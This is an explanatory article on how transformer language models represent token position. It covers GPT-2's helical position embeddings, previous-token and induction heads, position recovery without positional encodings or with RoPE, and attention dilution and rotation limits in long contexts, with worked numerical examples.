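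## What shape does token position take in hidden states?

GPT-2 has no RoPE, so its attention scores depend only on the hidden states. Head 11 in layer 4 still attends to the previous token in almost any text, so those hidden states must contain enough information to distinguish a token's position from those of its neighbours.

### GPT-2's position embeddings form a helix

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position embeddings of 768 numbers each. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to the trained vectors and found that three dimensions explain about 90% of their variance. In those dimensions the vectors trace a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. Storing position in a single coordinate would instead put the vectors on a straight line and leave the other 767 coordinates for content. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia examined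 have a clear helix, but in GPT-2 XL the shape is only faintly visible. In OpenAI's models, roughly the first 100 positions stray from the curve and lie further apart than later ones.

Token embeddings vary little in the three dimensions of the helix, so adding a position embedding to a token embedding mixes the two only slightly. A layer can still read the position from those three dimensions and the token from the rest of the hidden state.

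Nobody has established why the curve coils. Commenters on Yedidia's post suggested that coiling keeps the position vectors short. If 1,024 well-separated points lay on a straight line, some would be far from the origin. A coiled curve can be long and still stay close to the origin. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which rescales every hidden state to a standard size before a layer processes it, so a very long position vector would cause the part representing the token's content to shrink. Gibson (2025) measured the position embeddings of three GPT-2 models and found that their lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits the explanation but doesn't test it.

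Learned embeddings don't always take this form. Among Meta's OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model has position embeddings whose similarity rises and falls periodically with distance, as in GPT-2, but the 125-million-parameter model and the larger ones don't. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) reports helices in both halves of an encoder-decoder model, but that model's input vectors were sinusoids, which already trace circles.

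### Shifting a curve along itself

A helix has a property that helps with relative distance. Write an ideal one as

```
p(t) = ( r cos ωt,  r sin ωt,  c t )
```

where t is the position. To get from p(t) to the point k tokens earlier, rotate the first two coordinates backwards by the angle ωk and subtract ck from the third:

```
p(t − k) = R p(t) − (0, 0, c k)
```

The rotation R and the constant don't depend on t, so the same matrix and constant move every point on the curve back by k tokens. GPT-2's query and key computations include both a matrix and trained constants. A head can therefore learn "k tokens back" once and apply it anywhere in the text, even though the embeddings encode absolute positions. If the curve were a straight line, a constant alone would be enough, so this property doesn't explain why training produced a helix.

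Neighbouring points on a smooth curve are almost identical. This makes it hard to build a previous-token head in the obvious way, by shifting the query back by one token and taking its dot product with every key. Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle and turn by one degree per token, and the head scales its scores so that a perfect match gets 200. The middle column of the table shows the scores for a query that points at the previous token.

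| Distance back | Query points at the previous token | Query points along the curve | Along the curve, with a penalty of 10 for the current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 199.97 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 (previous token) | 200.00 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 199.97 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 199.88 | −10.5 | −10.5 |

The target's score differs from its neighbours' by 0.03 points, so the softmax gives them nearly equal weights. A query that points along the curve, in the direction of increasing position, separates adjacent tokens by 3.5 points and gives the latest tokens the highest scores. The causal mask removes everything after the current token, so if something also lowers the current token's score, the previous token gets the most weight. With the penalty in the last column, it gets about 97% of the weight among nearby tokens. On a plain circle, the scores would start to rise again more than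 90 tokens back, so a real head needs another dimension or signal to keep the scores of distant tokens low.

### How GPT-2's previous-token heads work

In the early previous-token heads of GPT-2 small, such as head 2 in layer 2 and head 3 in layer 3, attention scores before masking rise towards later tokens, with a dip at the current token. The dip comes from content, because these heads give low scores to tokens whose vectors match the current token's. If a word occurs twice in a row, the previous token should get the same penalty, and repeated tokens do disrupt the pattern.

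Head 11 in layer 4 is much more precise. It gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens together, while the ratio for head 3 in layer 3 is about two. Head 11's scores peak at the previous token instead of dipping at the current one.

Neither kind of head depends on the exact position embeddings at the input. When each group of ten consecutive positions shares one averaged embedding, GPT-2 small's predictions hardly change, and the main previous-token heads keep their attention patterns. Performance begins to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100. The finer position information comes from the causal mask, through early heads that attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens.

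Running a prompt that repeats a single token 1,024 times and subtracting the average hidden state shows the position information that these heads add, since any remaining differences between tokens must come from position. At layer 2, the resulting vectors again form a helix. It lies in almost the same three-dimensional space as the input helix, with angles of 8 to 10 degrees between the two spaces, but follows a different path. Averaging the layer 2 vectors in groups of ten badly damages the pattern of head 2 in that layer. The same averaging just before layer 4 barely affects head 11, which relies mostly on information from the earlier previous-token heads. Head 11's pattern does break down if every fifth token can't attend to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3.

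The weights suggest a similar division of labour. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measured how closely the directions each component reads match the directions other components write. In GPT-2 small, the heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position embeddings more than expected by chance, and almost all other heads read them less. For every induction head, the strongest link to its keys is from head 11 in layer 4.

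A head with strong links isn't necessarily essential to the model. In one prompt, GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. Changing head 11's attention so that it passed on the wrong previous token had little effect until its output was also doubled. Then "pirate" rose to 65% and "turtle" fell to 26%. When Wang replaced the head's output with its average, the model lost only 1.9% of its ability to copy repeated random sequences. Doing the same to five induction heads removed 60.8%. The earlier previous-token heads probably supply much of the same information directly.

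### Separating position from content

Repeating one token isolates position in an artificial text. To measure it in ordinary text, one can collect hidden states from many texts at the same layer and split each into four parts:

```
h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

μ        = average over all texts and positions
pos(t)   = average over texts at position t, minus μ
ctx(c)   = average over positions in text c, minus μ
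resid    = whatever is left
```

This is the arithmetic of a two-way analysis of variance, with vectors in place of single measurements. Take two texts of three tokens each and hidden states with only two entries:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (3, 5) | (3, 3) | (6, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Text B | (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (6, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Average | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | (6, 3) | (4, 3) |

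The overall mean μ is (4, 3). Subtracting it from the bottom row gives position vectors of (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and subtracting it from the last column gives context vectors of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first token of text A is then

```
(3, 5) = (4, 3) + (−2, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1)
```

In this example, the position vectors lie along the horizontal axis and the context vectors along the vertical axis, so the dot product of any position vector with any context vector is zero. A head that reads only the horizontal axis gets the position without the topic of the text. The residual (1, 1) is specific to this token in this text and has a component along each axis.

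In trained models, the position vectors have an estimated rank of about 8 to 13. This is far below the hundreds or thousands of entries in a hidden state, but above the three dimensions of the helix. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, averaged GPT-2's middle-layer hidden states over 128 passages from books and plotted the top six PCA dimensions in pairs. All fifteen plots had a clear pattern across positions. The helix is therefore a good but incomplete summary of the curve.

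In GPT-2 and in BERT, an encoder that also has learned position embeddings, the position vectors are nearly orthogonal to the context vectors. The position vectors also keep their structure when random tokens replace the text, so the average at each position does not merely reflect what people tend to write near the beginning or end of a passage.

A theorem shows that the low rank follows from smoothness. If the dot products between position vectors change smoothly with position, a few low-frequency waves approximate those products well, and the vectors lie close to a low-dimensional space. The theorem doesn't explain why a model would learn smooth vectors or settle whether the PCA curves are artefacts of that smoothness.

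Smooth position vectors also encourage local attention. The purely positional part of the score between tokens i and j is

```
pos(i)ᵀ W pos(j)          (W = the head's QK circuit)
```

If pos(j) changes little from one token to the next, this score does too. A head whose positional score peaks at one token must then also give high positional scores to that token's neighbours, so its attention tends to cover a neighbourhood. This argument depends on a condition that more than 43% of GPT-2's heads meet at over 80% of positions. Meeting the condition makes local attention easy to explain but doesn't guarantee it, because the parts of the score that involve content can override the positional preference. Smoothness also makes it hard for a head to pick out exactly one neighbour, which is why the early previous-token heads need their penalty on the current token.

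### Neurons that respond to position

Like attention heads, the neurons in each layer's MLP read the position curve. Each neuron takes the dot product of the hidden state with its own reading direction, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its writing direction to the residual stream. In OPT, the function returns zero for negative inputs, so a neuron is inactive when the function's input is negative.

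Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons in OPT whose activity depends on position. They first noticed neurons that were active only at the first few positions, whatever the text. To search systematically, they ran texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, and computed the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position:

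```
I = average over t of [ f(t) log( f(t)/f ) + (1 − f(t)) log( (1 − f(t))/(1 − f) ) ]
```

Here f(t) is how often the neuron is active at position t, and f is how often it is active overall. With natural logarithms, a neuron scores 0.69 if it is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second, and 0 if it is equally active everywhere. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05, a low threshold that a neuron active 66% of the time in the first half and 34% in the second would just pass.

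Many of these neurons depend on position much more clearly than the threshold requires. Some are active only within certain ranges of positions, and the pattern is the same in prose, mathematics and code. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten such neurons together cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant.

The geometry of hidden states could explain these ranges simply. A neuron of this type is active on one side of a flat boundary in hidden-state space. If position vectors lie on a curve, the curve crosses the boundary at a few points, and the neuron switches on or off at each one. A curve that winds back and forth crosses more often, which would give the neuron several active ranges. By the same reasoning, a sparse autoencoder trained on such hidden states would likely learn features that each cover one stretch of positions.

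Larger OPT models encode position less explicitly in single neurons. They may still represent it just as well, since examining neurons one at a time can't detect information spread thinly over hundreds of them. Recording when a neuron is active also doesn't show what the model uses it for.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, between 1% and 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were active on the same inputs. Some of these recurring neurons track position, so position neurons are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

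### A weaker signal in RoPE models

All of these models have learned position embeddings. In models with RoPE, the position part of the hidden states is much smaller. The position vectors are 0.76 to 0.84 times the size of the hidden states in GPT-2, but only 0.07 to 0.21 times in Llama 2, after subtracting the overall mean from the hidden states.

When Ning and colleagues repeated their plots with LLaMa 7B, on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, the shape was different too. The earliest positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud containing all the later ones. The pattern is visible only in the first few PCA dimensions. They could not tell whether RoPE causes this pattern. A head that averages over all earlier tokens would produce something similar without any rotation, because the tenth token changes such an average far more than the thousandth does.

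The contrast is sharper in encoders. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares versions of the encoder NeoBERT with different position encodings, using probes to predict each token's absolute position (1 to 512) from its hidden state. With absolute position embeddings, the probes explained 99% of the variance in the first two layers measured and at least 82% in all but the last. With RoPE, they never explained more than 32%. Encoders have no causal mask, however, so these results don't show how much position information a text-generating RoPE model can get from its mask.

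### Deleting position from the residual stream

Most of this evidence only describes hidden states, but Wang deleted directions related to position from three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models to see whether they could still copy. The Pythia models use RoPE and have up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The selection began with the weights. Wang scored each direction in the residual stream by how strongly the attention heads, the embeddings and the output layer read or write it, and kept the ten strongest. From those ten, Wang chose the two with the highest ratio of position to token content:

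```
ratio(v) = (coupling of v with the position vectors)² / (coupling of v with the token embeddings)²
```

GPT-2's position vectors are its learned position embeddings. Pythia has no such embeddings, so Wang estimated its position vectors by running 32 sequences of random tokens through each model and averaging the middle-layer hidden states at each position.

Wang then removed both directions at the input of every layer and before the output:

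```
x → x − V Vᵀ x          (the columns of V are the two directions)
```

Each test prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, but a model that can copy should predict them the second time. Wang measured copying as the drop in loss from the first block to the second. The loss, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. For comparison, Wang also deleted the two dominant positional directions, which are the top two PCA directions of the position vectors.

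| Model | Selected directions: copying removed | Selected directions: rise in loss on ordinary text | Dominant positional directions: copying removed | Dominant positional directions: rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 31.3% | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 32.1% | 4.2 |
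| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 87.9% | 6.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 68.1% | 9.3 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of copying in any of these models, so the selected directions clearly matter. Deleting the selected directions in GPT-2 small barely changed the loss on the first block, from 12.56 to 12.84, but raised the loss on the second from 0.25 to 11.89, so the repeat no longer helped the model.

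It is less clear that the selected directions matter *because* they carry position. If that were the reason, deleting the two directions along which position varies most should do similar damage, but in four of the six models it removed only 2% to 32% of copying. These two directions overlap only partly with the selected pair. A direction can also get a high ratio because it has little to do with token embeddings, even if it holds a modest share of the position information. Copying may still depend on position even where deleting the dominant directions has little effect. GPT-2's helix needs three dimensions and its full position curve needs more, so deleting two may leave enough for the previous-token heads to use.

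In the Pythia models, the last column for the selected pair shows that the loss on ordinary text rose by 8 to 10 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of at least 3,000. For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a total loss of only 10.8 nats. A model this badly damaged can't copy or do much else, so the result doesn't tie the two directions to copying in particular. Even the loss on the first block of random tokens, where there is nothing to copy, rose by 2.8 to 4.0 nats.

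The GPT-2 results are more specific, but deleting the two directions is still less targeted than removing heads. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of a group of 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of copying and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, about a third of the increase from deleting the two directions.

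## How do models know absolute position when given only relative distance, or none?

RoPE and NoPE models both have a causal mask, so the token at position 5 can attend to 5 tokens and the token at position 500 can attend to 500. An average over 5 hidden states differs from an average over 500 in predictable ways, and later layers can use those differences to estimate position.

### A head that computes 1/t

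Suppose every text begins with the same start token, and an attention head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones. If the head's value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, its output at position t is 1/t, because the start token gets 1/t of the weight.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single layer with no positional encoding (NoPE) can recover absolute position. In their construction, every token has the same key, so a head at position t attends equally to all t tokens so far, whatever the queries are. The head's OV circuit reads a coordinate that is nonzero only for the start token, which makes its output proportional to 1/t, and the layer's MLP converts this into t. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

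The signal loses precision quickly. The last column of the table shows how far off the estimated position would be if the head's output had an error of 0.0001.

| Position t | Output 1/t | Change at the next position | Error in estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 tokens |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 token |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | about 100 tokens |

Learned position embeddings can distinguish positions 1,000 and 1,001 as clearly as 10 and 11. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) accordingly describes the 1/t signal as weaker than absolute position encodings.

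Once the hidden states contain t, a later layer can compute relative distance. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the query at position t the entries (1, −t) and the key at position i the entries (i, 1):

```
(1, −t) · (i, 1) = i − t
```

The score falls by one point per token of distance, as in ALiBi with a slope of 1. The MLP can also write other functions of position. If it supplies i² as well, a head can compute

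```
(2(t − 1), −1) · (i, i²) = (t − 1)² − (i − (t − 1))²
```

The first term on the right is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The second term is zero at the previous token and negative everywhere else. A deeper NoPE head can therefore, in principle, attend a fixed distance back, although a first-layer head can't.

### Training without position encodings

In *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019), Irie, Zeyer and colleagues found that language models for speech recognition did better without sinusoids. On the test set, removing the sinusoids lowered perplexity from 66.1 to 63.4 with 12 layers and from 57.7 to 56.8 with 42 layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better, and a model that guesses uniformly among 60 words has a perplexity of 60. The models processed one sentence at a time, and sentences averaged about 20 words, a length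 at which 1/t is still fairly precise.

The attention maps of Irie and colleagues' 24-layer NoPE model are consistent with the model counting first and using the count later. Layers 2 and 3 average over roughly all positions, and layers 4 to 9 attend to nearby words. But the model with sinusoids shows similar patterns, so the averaging layers may have another purpose.

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) tested longer and more varied texts. On 1,024-token passages, its 1.3-billion-parameter NoPE model had a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position embeddings, 12.93 with sinusoids and 12.51 with ALiBi. NoPE was slightly worse than every alternative, unlike in the speech models. The perplexity gap between NoPE and sinusoids narrowed from 0.66 at 125 million parameters to 0.17 at 1.3 billion.

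Haviv and colleagues then trained probes to predict each token's absolute position from the hidden states of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. In the NoPE model, the probes started out no better than chance but could estimate position by the fourth layer. By the middle layers, they were about as accurate as the probes for the model with learned embeddings. Their estimates were precise near the beginning of a text and became less precise further on, as the 1/t account predicts.

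One experiment tested whether a model without positional encodings (NoPE) needs positional information by shuffling all the tokens before a chosen token and measuring the loss on that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model clearly uses word order. But the test doesn't show that it uses absolute position, because shuffling also breaks up phrases and changes relative distances.

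The effect depends on the causal mask, which encoders lack. When Haviv and colleagues trained an encoder without position encodings to fill in missing words, its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for encoders with position encodings.

Kazemnejad and colleagues reached a different view of what NoPE models learn after training models of about 107 million parameters with various encodings and comparing their attention patterns. NoPE's patterns were closest to those of T5's relative scheme and furthest from those of absolute encodings and RoPE. This doesn't contradict the probes, since a model can compute relative distance from absolute positions. The comparison also favours a match with T5. If a T5 head learns the same number for every range of distances, the numbers cancel in the softmax and the head is identical to a NoPE head. The measure used only the most similar pair of heads in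 each layer, so one such head would be enough to make two layers look alike.

### Shrinking variance and similar neighbours

The 1/t head needs a start token that it can recognize. Averaging also leaves traces of position that don't depend on any particular token. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, point to the variance of the entries in a head's output. An average of t independent random vectors has entries whose variance is proportional to 1/t. For an untrained model the size of GPT-2 small, they derive

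```
variance of attention output at position t = d²σ⁴ / t ≈ 0.094 / t
```

where d = 768 is the length of the hidden state and σ = 0.02 is the standard deviation of the initial weights.

LayerNorm's rescaling doesn't erase this signal, because the hidden state also contains the token's own vector, whose variance of 0.0004 is the same at every position. The attention output supplies over 99% of the total variance at position 1, 70% at position 100 and 32% at position 512. Rescaling the whole vector doesn't change these proportions.

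Chi and colleagues trained a probe that could estimate position even from an untrained model given random vectors as input. A successful position probe therefore doesn't show that a model *learned* to represent position. In a trained NoPE model, the variance still shrank with position in the lowest layer, but higher layers didn't follow this pattern.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that the similarity between hidden states carries position information. If attention averages over all tokens so far, the averages at positions 19 and 20 share 19 tokens, while those at positions 5 and 20 share only five. Their adjacency score is the proportion of cases in which the nearer of two earlier tokens has the hidden state more similar to the current token's. Random vectors score about 0.5.

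In one 22-token example, the token embeddings scored 0.39 in an untrained model and 0.54 in a trained one. After every attention layer, the scores were at least 0.84. Averages over 256 examples of each of four tasks were somewhat lower. In trained models, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 after the first layer and from 0.76 to 0.85 after the sixth.

Zuo and colleagues applied the same score to the variance. After the first layer of the trained models, variance ordered the tokens better than similarity did in three of the four tasks. By the sixth layer, its score had dropped as low as 0.43. Variance therefore seems to be a good signal in early layers but unreliable in later ones, which fits what Chi and colleagues found. These models had about 10 million parameters and worked on short strings of digits, so the result may not carry over to language.

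### From variance to attention scores

The two accounts turn out to be closely related. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, analysed a NoPE transformer with no trained weights and no MLP, in which each layer uses the normalized hidden states as queries, keys and values. If the token vectors are independent, then after the first layer any two hidden states with i > j satisfy

```
xᵢ · xⱼ = 2 / (e + i − 1)
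second-layer score(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)
```

The dot product doesn't depend on j, so before normalization every earlier token is equally similar to the current one. But later tokens average over more vectors, so the variance of the hidden state at j and its length, ‖xⱼ‖, shrink as j increases. Normalization divides by that length, which gives higher similarity scores to later tokens, the ones closest to the current token.

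For a token at position 50, the formula gives scores of 0.018 for position 1, 0.029 for position 10 and 0.034 for position 49. The scores for positions 48 and 49 differ by only 0.00004, so the preference for nearby tokens is very faint. This preference became stronger in the third and fourth layers of a simulation.

Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter NoPE model. Its second-layer scores rose towards the current token much more steeply than the simplified model predicts, because the learned weights amplify the pattern. The first layer's MLP reversed the pattern and the next LayerNorm restored it, for reasons that remain unexplained.

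*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2025, argues that the causal mask biases attention towards earlier positions. This bias accumulates over several layers, so it is compatible with higher scores for nearby tokens. For example, if each of three tokens attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens in two layers, and we ignore the residual stream, the first token contributes 61% of the third token's final average, the second 28% and the third 11%. The first token contributes most because every average in the first layer includes it.

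### Local layers keep the signal from fading

A head that averages over the whole text gives neighbouring tokens nearly identical outputs once the text is long. Models that alternate NoPE global layers with local ones avoid this problem. Dawes and colleagues compare the similarity of two outputs d tokens apart when a head averages evenly over all t tokens or over only the last w:

```
global:   cosine similarity = √((t − d) / t)
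local:    cosine similarity = 1 − d/w      (zero if d ≥ w)
```

| Tokens apart | Global, t = 100 | Global, t = 1,000 | Local, w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0 |

The local column works the same way at any position in the text. A global NoPE layer that receives its outputs can favour nearby tokens by comparing hidden states, without needing either token's absolute position. Dawes and colleagues trained models with up to 350 million parameters and found this preference in the attention scores of the models' NoPE layers. The preference was present before training and grew stronger during it. This may be why probes for absolute position fail on such models even though they can handle word order.

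### Absolute position in RoPE models

If a RoPE head's scores depend on absolute position, that information must come from the hidden states the head uses to compute its queries and keys. Kim and colleagues simulated this by adding RoPE to their transformer, which had no trained weights. From the second layer on, the scores depended on absolute position as well as offset. Removing the causal mask eliminated the dependence on absolute position.

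Kim and colleagues then ran 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B and averaged the attention scores over texts and heads. To remove the effect of relative distance, they subtracted the average score at each offset. In every layer they show except the first, the remaining scores still differed between the first few tokens of the text and the rest. These remaining scores ranged from about −1 to 1, while typical scores range from −10 to 10. Raising a token's score by one point multiplies its weight relative to other tokens by about 2.7, so the effect isn't negligible, but they did not establish whether it changes the models' predictions.

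Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the effect separately for each head. They fitted two regressions to the attention scores, one using only the offset and one that also includes the two absolute positions:

```
baseline:   score(i, j) = f(i − j)
full:       score(i, j) = f(i − j) + a·i + b·j
leakage:    ΔR² = R²(full) − R²(baseline)
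```

R² is the proportion of variance that a regression explains. The function f has a separate free value for every offset, so the baseline can fit any relative pattern, including RoPE's waves. The added terms are linear, so they may miss part of a signal that follows a curve such as 1/t.

On texts of 256 tokens, leakage averaged 1.4% of the score variance in Llama 3.2 3B, 1.5% in Qwen2.5 3B and 1.8% in Mistral 7B, though one head in Mistral reached 24%. These averages roughly agree with Kim and colleagues' measurements, since a pattern a tenth as large as the scores accounts for about 1% of their variance. Most of the leakage comes from the start of the text. It was between 25% and 31% for queries at the first five positions and about 0.3% beyond position 200. In Llama 3.2 1B, random tokens produced about as much leakage as ordinary text, so it doesn't depend on the text's meaning.

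### Removing the mask or the rotations

To find the source of the leakage, Ruscio and colleagues changed the attention computation in every layer without retraining the model. In some tests they removed the causal mask, which made attention bidirectional. In others they disabled RoPE, either by leaving out the rotations or by shuffling which pair of dimensions rotates at which frequency.

| Model | Unchanged | No causal mask | No rotations | Shuffled frequencies |
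|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

Removing the mask eliminated 65% to 91% of the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this part to the softmax, whose denominator has more terms at later positions. If all scores are equal, for example, the previous token gets half the weight at position 2 and a tenth at position 10. They attribute the rest to position information in the residual stream.

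That division is hard to accept as stated. The regressions use scores from before the softmax, so a head's own denominator can't affect its ΔR². The denominators of earlier layers can, but only by changing the hidden states, so both parts reach the scores through the residual stream. The experiment still shows that most of the leakage depends on the mask. The remainder could come from the start token or the edges of the text, since a token near an edge has fewer neighbours on one side. It could also partly reflect how models behave when they run without a mask they were trained with.

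Disabling RoPE doubled or tripled the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the rotations normally obscure position information in the hidden states. The increase could also occur because removing the rotations removes much of the variation due to distance. Absolute position would then explain a larger share of the remaining variation, even if its effect stayed the same.

They also claim that the balance between the two parts depends on the architecture, with the residual stream mattering least in Qwen, which uses a rescaled version of RoPE. The reported numbers are too inconsistent for a precise comparison, because an overall proportion can't be lower than the proportion in every layer. In Llama, the proportion of leakage that survives without the mask is between 50% and 70% in every layer but 35% overall. In Qwen, it is between 15% and 30% in every layer but 9% overall.

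### What the first token contributes

The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on its own embedding. Llama and Mistral place the same start token before every text, and its hidden states were identical across all the prompts that Ruscio and colleagues tested. Any head that attends to it receives the same vector each time, as the 1/t construction requires. Qwen adds no start token, so the hidden state at the first position varies with the first token of the text. In two heads of an early Qwen layer, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of the head's output.

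To test how much the start token matters, Ruscio and colleagues replaced its embedding with that of a random token in Llama 3.2 3B with the causal mask removed. Leakage at the first five positions fell about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. This shows that the start token's embedding contributes to the leakage. It doesn't test the explanation based on a constant hidden state, because without the mask the first token can attend to the whole text and its hidden states vary with that text. When they replaced the first token's hidden state at every layer with an average from the middle of the same text, leakage rose to 0.147.

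Attempts to locate the leakage more precisely failed. In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting the direction in the hidden states that best predicts position reduced average leakage by only 3%. Zeroing the outputs of the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, less than the 17% reduction from zeroing 52 random heads.

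## How well does the sense of distance survive in long texts?

With RoPE, position affects attention scores only through the offset between two tokens, yet models that use it can fail on long texts. Long texts contain offsets that never occurred in training, and attention is spread over more tokens. Rotations that are tiny over a few hundred tokens become large over many thousands, and rounding errors grow.

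### Copying from a fixed distance

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained transformers with one layer and one head to output the second-to-last token of a sequence. The training sequences had 8 to 16 random tokens from a vocabulary of 20. With RoPE, accuracy fell from 1.00 on 12 tokens to 0.83 on 48. With learned position embeddings, accuracy was 1.00 at the training lengths but about 0.07 beyond them, where guessing would give 0.05.

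The learned embeddings fail because training never updates the vectors for positions after the 16th. These keep their random starting values, or shrink to zero if training includes weight decay. In a 48-token sequence, neither the last token nor the target has a trained position vector, so the head attends to some fixed position among the first 16. Stretching the table of trained vectors to cover the longer sequence didn't help.

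With RoPE, average attention peaked at the correct offset in every training run and at every length. The head scores an offset of one token the same way in a long text as in a short one. The peak could move only if one of the larger offsets possible in a longer text scored higher, for example because the rotating pairs had realigned.

The weight on the target still declines, because the softmax divides it by a sum with more terms:

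```
weight on target = 1 / (1 + (L − 1) r)
```

Here L is the length of the text and r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target's. A curve of nearly this form, fitted to the trained heads, gives the target 94% of the attention in a text of 12 tokens and 54% in a text of 48. If the curve held at 4,000 tokens, the target would get about 1%. To keep the target's share of attention constant, the gap between its score and the other tokens' scores would have to grow with the logarithm of the length.

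Attention declined less than half as fast when the task was to copy from two or three tokens back. The heads learned the rotated-query construction for those offsets, but a cruder solution for the adjacent token. In the cruder solution, the positional score peaks at the *current* token and content lowers that token's score, much as in GPT-2's early previous-token heads.

Dilution affects heads in large models very unequally. In AdaRoPE, Wang and colleagues measured how many tokens a head effectively attends to:

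```
effective length = 1 / Σⱼ αᵢⱼ²
```

A head's effective length is 100 if it attends evenly to 100 tokens and 1 if it attends to a single token. In Llama 3 8B, one head in the first layer had an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A head in layer 29 stayed at one or two tokens as the text grew. A head can stay this focused if its target token scores far enough above the others. If the target scores 15 points more than every other token, it still gets 96% of the attention in a text of 128,000 tokens.

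### Angles that never occurred in training

In a model with rotary position embeddings, copying the previous token uses the same small rotations at any text length, but retrieving something from far back may use rotations that never occurred in training. For example, with 64-dimensional heads, a base of 10,000 and training texts of 2,048 tokens, 11 of the 32 pairs of dimensions never complete a full turn during training, so the greater distances in a longer text rotate them to new angles.

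In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter RoPE model. When they tested it on texts twice its training length, it failed every time to retrieve the facts planted in them.

A common remedy slows the rotations. Position interpolation divides every frequency by the extension factor s, which brings all the angles back into the trained range. But it moves the target of a positional head. For example, a previous-token head rotates its query back by the angle that used to correspond to one token, and at the new frequencies that angle corresponds to s tokens. YaRN, a more popular method, avoids this by slowing mainly the slow pairs and leaving the fast ones almost unchanged.

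In Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gelberg and colleagues found that a positional head kept its average attention pattern under YaRN, while a head that matches content shifted its attention to different tokens. They argue that no rescaling method can avoid this shift, because keeping the slow pairs within their trained angles requires dividing their frequencies by at least s. At twice the training length, YaRN kept perplexity steady, but retrieval was about as poor as if the earlier part of the text had been cut off. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) also describes models with an unsuitable base that have low perplexity but retrieve poorly. Low perplexity on a long text is therefore weak evidence that a model can use long distances.

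### Slow rotations and matching by content

A head that finds a name or a fact wherever it occurred needs scores that barely change with distance. Barbero and colleagues argue that this is why Gemma 7B relies heavily on slow pairs, and that even these become unreliable in long texts. The table shows the score from a single pair near the slow end of RoPE at two bases, when the query and key have length 1 in that pair and point the same way before rotation.

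| Distance in tokens | 1/10,000 radian per token | 1/500,000 radian per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 1.000 |
| 31,000 | −1.00 | 0.998 |
| 128,000 | 0.97 | 0.967 |

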